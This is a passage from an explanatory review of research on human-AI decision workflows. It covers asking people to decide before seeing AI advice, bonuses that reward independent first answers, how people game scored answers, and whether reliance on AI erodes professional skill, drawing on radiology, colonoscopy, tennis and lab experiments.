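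Telling the final reader whether an opinion came from an AI or a person may help. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review marks made by either an AI or another radiologist. They corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't. They were also better at correcting the AI's errors than a colleague's. Even so, final accuracy was lower when the AI had read the scans first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did and the second readers didn't catch enough of them.

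## Will people work on a first judgement when they know AI advice is coming?

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person's first answer affects the result. In an ordinary decide-first workflow it often doesn't, because people can replace it as soon as the advice appears, and usually only the final answer counts. Someone who understands this can enter any first answer, wait for the AI, and start thinking only if the AI seems unsure, which makes the workflow AI-first in practice.

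Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters who decide when to check shows how tempting this is. As before, a right final answer is worth 1 to the recruiter, and effort always reveals the right answer but subtracts 0.1. A recruiter who works on each candidate before seeing the AI's score therefore gets 0.90.

People can instead guess, look at the score, and work only if they are still less than 90% sure. After subtracting effort, this is worth 0.91 with a 75% AI and about 0.944 with an 87.5% AI, as in the earlier example. That is 0.01 more than working at once with the weaker AI, and about 0.044 more with the stronger one. If no advice were coming, a guess would be worth only 0.50 and everyone would do the work.

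### Rewarding the first answer

An employer could remove the temptation by paying for good first answers. Suppose a right first answer earns an extra $w$. A guess is right half the time, so guessing earns $w/2$ on average, while working earns all of it. If guessing first pays $V$ without the bonus, the recruiter will work at once when

$$0.90 + w \;\ge\; V + \tfrac{1}{2}w, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w \ge 2\,(V-0.90).$$

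| AI alone | Payoff from guessing first | Bonus needed for a right first answer | Team accuracy gained by working first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.910 | 0.02 | 1.0 point |
| 87.5% | 0.944 | 0.09 | 1.6 points |
| 96.9% | 0.984 | 0.17 | 0.7 points |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.20 | none |

The bonus never has to exceed 0.2, because even a perfect AI can save the recruiter only the 0.1 that effort costs. More generally, if effort costs $C$ and raises the chance of a right first answer from $g$ to $h$, a bonus of

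$$\frac{C}{h-g}$$

is always enough. That is 0.2 when effort raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, but 0.5 when it raises accuracy only to 70%, which is closer to what real recruiters manage.

A capped bonus can still be poor value. With the 87.5% AI, the employer pays almost 0.09 per candidate to get 1.6 more right answers per hundred. If the bonus comes on top of existing pay, this makes sense only if the employer values a right answer at least 5.6 times as much as the recruiter does. With the 96.9% AI, that rises to more than 25 times. An employer with a very good AI would need some reason other than accuracy to pay for first answers, such as keeping people in practice.

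### Why paying for the final answer gets so expensive

The simpler approach is to pay people more for correct final answers, but the pay needed to keep them checking grows without limit as the AI improves, a problem called incentive collapse. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative notes that a firm facing these costs may rationally give up on human oversight and accept occasional failures.

Yin and colleagues show that common ways of checking quality don't help, including spot checks on a random sample of answers and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers. These methods all depend on whether the final answer is right, and with a very accurate AI it almost always is, whether or not anyone checked it. But the AI's accuracy has no effect on first answers recorded before its advice appears.

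Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for correcting planted errors, which can be far cheaper. Suppose a reviewer who puts in effort $e$ catches a share $e$ of the AI's errors, and that effort costs them $e^2/2$. The AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and the employer wants the reviewer to catch half of those errors.

- Paying for right final answers, the employer has to offer 50 for each one.
- With errors planted in 5% of cases, a bonus of 10 for each corrected error is enough. The average cost is 0.25 per case.

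The first figure is so high partly because pay in the model can't fall below zero. A fine of 50 for each wrong answer would motivate people just as well and cost the employer very little, but few people would accept such a contract.

The employer can plant an error by altering a correct AI answer or reusing a real mistake that someone corrected earlier. Reused mistakes are harder to recognise as tests because they look like the AI's other mistakes. Yin and colleagues tried their method in simulations where people respond exactly as the model predicts, so the results don't show how real reviewers would behave. The bonus is for catching errors after the advice has appeared, so a reviewer who has to decide first could still guess and do all their checking later.

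### Do people really hold back?

No experiment seems to have varied only whether people are told to expect AI advice and then compared their first answers. The closest is *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024), in which almost 1,500 people estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Some gave a single estimate for each apartment, without advice. The others gave a first estimate, saw an algorithm's, and then gave a final one, so by the second apartment they knew that advice was coming.

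When pay was fixed, people in the advice groups spent about six seconds less on their first estimates than people who had no advice. The theory predicts this, but the advice groups had also seen the algorithm's estimates for earlier apartments, which may have taught them about prices and made them quicker. Linking pay to performance added about five seconds to first estimates in the advice groups but didn't consistently make those estimates more accurate, so the time lost under fixed pay may not have mattered much.

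Psychologists have also worried that people who expect advice from another person may give only a rough first guess. When they told only some participants to expect advice, those participants' first estimates weren't consistently rougher than the others'.

People don't hold back as much effort on a first judgement as they could. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people sorted blurred images into 16 categories. They answered first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and that a $5 bonus depended only on their final answer in one randomly chosen round. They could have clicked on anything, followed the AI, and had an 85% chance of the bonus.

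People in the comparison group spent an average of 14.5 seconds on their first answer and 6.7 seconds reconsidering when the AI disagreed. Their first answers were right 47% of the time, compared with 6% for random clicking. Their final answers were right 81% of the time, but they would have done better by always following the AI. Every participant got advice, so we can't tell whether they would have worked even harder without it.

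The other half of the participants knew that a researcher would review, on a video call, how often they had switched to the AI's answer. They switched less often, and their final accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower. But they didn't spend significantly longer on their first answers or get significantly more of them right. Monitoring how much people use AI may therefore make them less willing to take its advice without getting them to work harder on their own first answers.

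Professional tennis offers evidence from real work. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks where the ball lands. Officials made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's assessment, but knew it might overrule them. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 matches before the change with 589 after it. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, officials' initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with Hawk-Eye, but the difference wasn't significant. So there is no sign that officials became careless because a machine could correct them.

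But an official's first call still mattered a great deal. Hawk-Eye corrected only about a third of mistaken "in" calls near the line and a fifth of mistaken "out" calls, because players challenged so few of them. When it did overrule an official, the whole stadium saw. The officials' situation was much closer to a workflow that scores first answers than to one that discards them.

### What happens when pay changes

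The theory does seem right that effort matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people saw AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports, and they were less likely to correct the AI when correcting it took extra work. But experiments on pay suggest it can be hard to reward effort without also rewarding something else.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. The AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$ and the person with probability $P_H$. A right answer earns $\gamma$, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and solving the case takes effort worth $\lambda$. The person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

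$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

Suppose effort counts as a loss of $\lambda = 0.1$ when the total at stake is 1. Someone whose own accuracy $P_H$ is 80% should then accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time, because the effort saved makes up for any lost accuracy. A bonus of $\lambda/P_H$ (here 0.125) for right answers reached alone removes this bias, so people accept advice only from an AI at least as accurate as they are.

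They tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. People could see the AI's answer and confidence when they chose whether to accept that answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving images on which the AI's confidence was low.

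| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of AI answers that people accepted outright. But many people who chose to solve an image then gave the AI's answer anyway. Some must have reached it by working it out themselves, because the AI was often right. Others admitted choosing to solve images only to collect the bonus. The group with a bonus on every image also completed the most images, which suggests that the bonus didn't lead them to think much more about each one.

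Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as highly significant, but their test statistics are far too large for groups of 60 people. The differences are about a tenth of the normal variation between individuals, so they could easily be due to chance. A more promising finding is that the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on images where people tend to beat the AI, but this could easily be due to chance too. The fall in reliance, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

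A decide-first workflow would have prevented the copying, because people would have had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. So a bonus for independent work probably makes more sense in that workflow than in one where people can see the advice first and claim to have ignored it.

Bonuses and penalties for accuracy can also make people more willing to think for themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, some people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder of this on every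 question.

| | No AI, nothing at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI available, nothing at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Times people asked the AI, out of six | – | – | 5.3 | 4.5 |

With money at stake, people asked the AI less and got more answers right, but they still did worse than people who had no AI. Anyone less than 50% sure of an answer should have declined the question, but people with the AI declined only 8% of questions and got 76% wrong. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without AI. These stakes didn't make people with the AI as cautious as people without it, though higher stakes might have had more effect.

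In the apartment experiment, by contrast, linking pay to performance made people rely on the algorithm more. After the first apartment, people with individual performance pay moved their estimates about 9 percentage points further towards the algorithm's than those with fixed pay. That algorithm was much better at the task than they were, while the AI in the film experiments was nearly always wrong. In both cases, pay for accuracy moved people towards the more accurate source. When the AI is very accurate, such pay will usually make people rely on it more, which is good for accuracy but gives them no reason to work on a first answer.

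### Ways to game a scored first answer

People who know how an employer will use their first answer may not report what they think. Almog and colleagues found that the tennis officials began to favour "in" on close calls, though they didn't become less accurate. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls landing up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

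The likely reason is that the two mistakes have different consequences. Overturning an "in" call usually settles the point. But a mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire has to decide whether to award or replay the point, and the players may argue. The matches weren't randomly assigned, and among tournaments that appeared both before and after the change, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Still, after Hawk-Eye overruled officials during a match, they also shifted their later calls to avoid repeating the mistake.

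People may also exaggerate when their first answers are probabilities. An employer can encourage honesty with a quadratic score. If someone reports probability $r$, they score $1-(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $1-r^2$ if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 60% scores 0.76 on average by reporting 60%, and only 0.60 by claiming to be certain. But suppose a rule then averages their report with the AI's, which they expect to be 40%. To get the average up to 60%, they have to report 80%. That lowers their expected score only from 0.76 to 0.72, and they may accept the loss to get the decision they want.

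When one answer is much more common than the other, people can score well without looking. In cancer screening, someone who calls every scan healthy will be right more than 99% of the time. Careful work adds less than one percentage point to the accuracy of first answers, so a simple bonus for being right would have to be very large to encourage it. The employer would have to pay far more for finding a cancer than for clearing a healthy scan, and then watch for people who call back too many healthy women.

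Secretly using another AI is harder to prevent. Someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so careful work can raise their accuracy by as much as 50 percentage points. If they can consult an outside AI that is right 99% of the time, careful work adds at most one point. The bonus needed to motivate careful work therefore grows as the outside AI improves, and incentive collapse returns. Requiring evidence of effort doesn't solve this. The essay-writing software unlocked its chatbot only after people had made an argument, but an outside AI can write that argument too.

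Automatic scoring might even encourage it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found that people doing an online work task used outside tools, including language models, more when they knew an AI rather than a person would judge their work. They also produced more work of lower quality, although the outside tools didn't seem to be the cause.

Finally, an employer can't score a first answer without something to compare it with. Holstein and colleagues expect bonuses to be hard to use when quality is subjective, results take years to appear, or salaries are fixed. If the right answer is known for only some cases, the employer can score those and pay a larger bonus for each. For example, scoring one case in ten with a bonus ten times as large gives people the same average reward, as long as they can't tell which cases count.

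When nobody knows the right answer, the employer could pay a bonus to colleagues who independently give the same first answer. But they would all earn the bonus if everyone said "yes" without looking.

Paying people when their first answer matches the AI's would avoid that problem. In the recruiter example with the 87.5% AI, careful work matches the AI 87.5% of the time and a guess matches it half the time, so a bonus of about 0.12 would be enough, compared with 0.09 when the right answer is known. But people would lose the bonus whenever they were right and the AI was wrong, which is when their judgement is most needed.

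## What do these designs cost, and do their benefits last?

Even if first answers earn no bonus, they take working time that an employer pays for. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules to each one's symptoms. The best medicine scored one point, and a weaker but valid one scored half a point. The AI alone would have scored 70%. Some participants saw an overall countdown and a 60-second timer for each alien, while the rest saw no timers.

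| | AI first, no timer | Decide first, no timer | AI first, timer | Decide first, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per alien | 76 | 79 | 41 | 55 |
| Average score | 77% | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Gave the AI's answer when a better one existed | 41% | 36% | 59% | 44% |

Without the timer, the two workflows didn't differ significantly on any of these measures. With it, people who decided first relied less on bad advice but took 14 seconds longer on each alien, and their average score per alien was about the same. At those speeds, someone deciding first would treat about 22 aliens in 20 minutes and earn 16.6 points, while someone seeing the advice first would treat 29 and earn 21.7. So under time pressure, deciding first reduced output by about a quarter.

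Some of the extra time may come from the timer, which gave people who decided first another 20 seconds to reconsider. But in an earlier experiment with 159 people, deciding first took 17 seconds longer with or without a timer. People there who had worked with a timer kept much the same pace after it was removed, so time pressure may change how people use advice for some time after it ends.

Professionals seem to lose less time. Neither the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues nor the veterinary radiologists took significantly longer when they answered first, probably because they had to examine the case either way. A fixed wait could slow them more on easy cases. German radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal, and a 30-second wait for advice, as in the meal experiment, would be nearly twice as long.

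### Late help and reluctant users

Advice can also become less useful while people wait for it. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people had 10 minutes to write a council member's essay, and those who got the chatbot late scored about half as much as those who got it early. Of those with early access, 36% used it mainly to summarise the documents, and a summary is less useful to someone who has already read them.

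With 30 minutes, the late group scored higher, though not significantly. If the gap between the two groups changed steadily with the time available, they would score the same at about 22 minutes. That estimate is based on only two time limits, but in a pilot with no limit, people took 20 minutes on average. This suggests that late access starts to help only when people have at least as much time as they would choose to take.

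It's harder to estimate how many people would stop using such a design. Giuseppe Riva predicts in Communications of the ACM that consumers will abandon demanding systems. This is an expert's opinion, and experiments can't test the prediction well because they pay participants to finish. Professionals avoid inconvenient software too, as the German radiologists did when they went back to their usual program for the harder scans. An employer could require staff to answer before seeing the AI's advice, but then everyone would appear in the logs as a user, whether or not they had thought about the case.

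### Does the effort turn into skill?

The extra time might be worthwhile if it made people better at the job. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested this with three experiments on nutrition decisions in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). In the first, people saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing. In the second, they chose first and saw both afterwards. In both experiments, people made better decisions with the AI but didn't learn. In the third, people saw only the explanation and had to reach their own conclusion from it, and they did learn.

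This is a possible problem for decide-first workflows, because someone who has already answered can accept or reject a recommendation without studying the reasons for it. If the AI gives only an explanation, they have to use it. A design that builds skill may therefore need to leave people some work to do after they see the AI's information.

But in later experiments on cancer diagnosis, people learned even though they saw the AI's full answer. For *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital to judge whether growths on lung scans were cancerous. Everyone attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then judged 30 scans. The AI outlined each growth and gave the probability that it was cancerous, along with measurements such as its volume. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

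The first experiment, with 336 of the novices, varied whether they had the AI in the workshop, on the 30 scans, or both.

| | No AI on the 30 scans | AI on the 30 scans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the workshop | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| AI in the workshop | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Training with the AI raised later unaided accuracy by 3.2 points. Having it only on the 30 scans raised accuracy by more. Those novices found 71% of the cancers, compared with 79% for novices who never had the AI, but were more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms.

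In the second experiment, 80 novices had the AI for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On the last 15, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for people who had never had the AI. They also made more varied mistakes. A majority vote among three of them would have been right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for three from the other group.

These novices didn't simply copy the AI. They departed from its answer 76% of the time when it was wrong and 14% of the time when it was right. He and colleagues argue that people can learn from complete answers as long as they can still see the evidence and have a reason to study it. Here, the scan stayed on the screen, and the best 3% of participants won about $29. But the unaided scans came straight after the assisted ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learning would last for months. It also had no group that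 decided before seeing the AI's answer.

### What happens after months with AI?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the live image. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those performed without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

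Different patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the fall. Bauer (2026) notes in *The Institutional Window* that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused it, and that the paper reporting the fall now has a correction restoring a variable missing from the original analysis.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

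| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate after the AI was removed was about the same as before they had used it, once the analysis accounted for which doctor had performed each procedure. So they seem neither to have learned from the AI nor to have lost skill.

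This doesn't rule out a loss like the Polish one. The 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose the habit of searching. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 procedures each after the AI was gone. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors.

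In all of this work the software marked the image during the search, so none of it shows whether deciding first would protect skill.

### Why one session can't show habituation

People's use of a tool changes as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the effects that a trial would need to measure. Suppose a doctor working without AI is right 70% of the time. In the first session with a decide-first workflow, accuracy rises to 80%. Six months later the doctor has learned that a careless first answer has no consequences, and accuracy is 74%. If the software then goes down, the doctor is right only 66% of the time. With these invented numbers:

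- The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points (80% against 70%).
- The habituation effect is a loss of 6 (74% against 80%).
- The overall effect after six months is a gain of 4 (74% against 70%).
- The skilling effect, which is what remains when the tool is gone, is a loss of 4 (66% against 70%).

A single session measures only the first of these. A longer experiment doesn't necessarily help. Many trials show the AI's advice on randomly chosen cases and hide it on others, with the same doctors handling both. If the habits in this example formed just as strongly in such a trial, it would end up comparing 74% with 66%. The measured gain would be 8 points, twice the true one, because the doctors' unaided work had got worse.

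Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout and others never, while the rest start or stop using it at different dates. Comparing new and long-standing users in the same month shows any habituation, and comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows its effect on skill. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study had a comparison group of doctors who went without AI over the same months. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated exposure at all. A trial testing whether deciding before seeing the advice preserves skill would also need a group that saw the advice first for just as long.

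Some field evidence covers people who judge first over long periods. Tennis officials' first calls were no less accurate in the years after Hawk-Eye arrived, although its public corrections gave them an unusually strong reason to stay accurate. The German screening study followed radiologists for more than a year and a half, but its main results pool the whole period, so they can't show whether first readings got better or worse as the radiologists got used to the alerts.

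### How much practice keeps a skill alive?

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a worker who is less skilled than the AI but has to take over when it fails. The AI fails with probability $\pi$, and the worker stays engaged in a share $h$ of cases. If the AI's ability is $\alpha$ and the worker's is $s$, the worker's skill changes over one period by

$$(1-\pi)(\alpha-s)\,\big[\phi\,\pi\,h-\gamma\,(1-h)\big],$$

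where $\phi$ is the rate of learning and $\gamma$ the rate of skill loss. The first term in the brackets is what the worker learns from failures while engaged. The second is what they lose by leaving cases to the AI. Skill holds steady when the two are equal, which requires

$$h=\frac{\gamma}{\phi\pi+\gamma}.$$

With $\phi=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.3$, a worker gains 0.5 units of skill from each AI failure they meet while engaged and loses 0.3 units in each case where they aren't engaged. If the AI fails in 20% of 1,000 cases, the worker has to be engaged in 750 to break even. Those 750 include 150 failures, which add $0.5\times150=75$ units, and the other 250 cases take away $0.3\times250=75$. If the AI improves and fails in only 5% of cases, a worker engaged in 750 meets about 38 failures and gains about 19 units, but still loses 75. To break even, they now have to be engaged in about 923.

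As the AI improves, an employer has less reason to pay for this practice because workers need to take over less often. In the model, if workers can't leave, an employer never keeps them more engaged in response to better future reliability, and often keeps them less engaged. That may change if workers can leave, because a job that builds skill is more attractive.

Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, applies the formula to several professions. The required share is 75% for software development, assuming the AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% for radiology, assuming it fails 10% of the time. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, and the high rate of skill loss assumed for radiology is based partly on the disputed colonoscopy study.

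They also depend on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. Bauer relaxes it by supposing that checking a correct answer teaches a fraction $\kappa$ as much as handling a failure, so that

$$h=\frac{\gamma}{\phi\,[\kappa+\pi(1-\kappa)]+\gamma}.$$

The next table uses the same learning and loss rates as the example.

| AI's failure rate | Correct cases teach nothing ($\kappa=0$) | Half as much ($\kappa=0.5$) | Just as much ($\kappa=1$) |
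|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 50% | 38% |
| 5% | 92% | 53% | 38% |
| 1% | 98% | 54% | 38% |

Bauer expects $\kappa$ to be low because inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment judged so badly when they saw a wrong suggestion. But that experiment measured how far advice sways people on the current case, not what they learn from it. Someone who makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's gets practice on every case, even when the AI is right. The AI's answer then serves as feedback, and a more reliable AI gives better feedback. This is the best argument for expecting decide-first workflows to preserve skill. Gajos and Mamykina's second experiment counts against it, because people who answered first and then saw the AI's answer didn't learn.

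### Deciding first in only some cases

Having people decide first on only a sample of cases would save time. In the timed alien experiment, deciding first on every case added about a third to the time per decision. Deciding first on one case in ten would add about 3% to the average time per decision.

Whether one case in ten is enough to maintain skill depends mostly on how quickly people lose it. With the rates in the table, 38% of cases are needed even under the most favourable assumption. If people lost skill a tenth as fast as they gained it, and learned equally from every case, about 9% would be enough. Without better estimates of those rates, an employer can't use the formula to set a quota.

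The sample could be the cases where answering first helps most. Swaroop and colleagues studied people who got a random mix of designs under time pressure. Among those who tended to follow bad advice, deciding first raised the average score on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% but made little difference on easy ones. The other participants scored about as well on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first, and they were faster. A system could identify the people who need slowing down, because those who overrelied on advice in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half too. But the analysis was exploratory and probably included only about two dozen overreliant people.

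Mixing designs can make people less careful when they see advice first. Without time pressure, people who saw advice first on only some puzzles followed bad advice on those puzzles significantly more often than people who always saw it first. Swaroop and colleagues attribute this to scarcity, meaning that people rely more on help they don't always get. They found no such effect under time pressure, when people were already relying heavily on the AI.

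If staff were asked for a first answer only on hard cases, they would soon learn that the request means the AI is unsure, and they might relax whenever the advice appears straight away. They would also get no practice on ordinary cases. An employer could instead choose which people must answer first. Singh and colleagues give the example of Shell, which requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

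Drawing cases at random avoids sending a signal and gives the employer a regular measure of how well people judge without help. If first answers on the sampled cases became less accurate over several months, the employer could notice the decline before the AI failed. But people who know that advice is coming may put in less effort, so less accurate first answers wouldn't necessarily mean a loss of skill. Withholding the advice on a few of the sampled cases would help the employer distinguish lower effort from lost skill.
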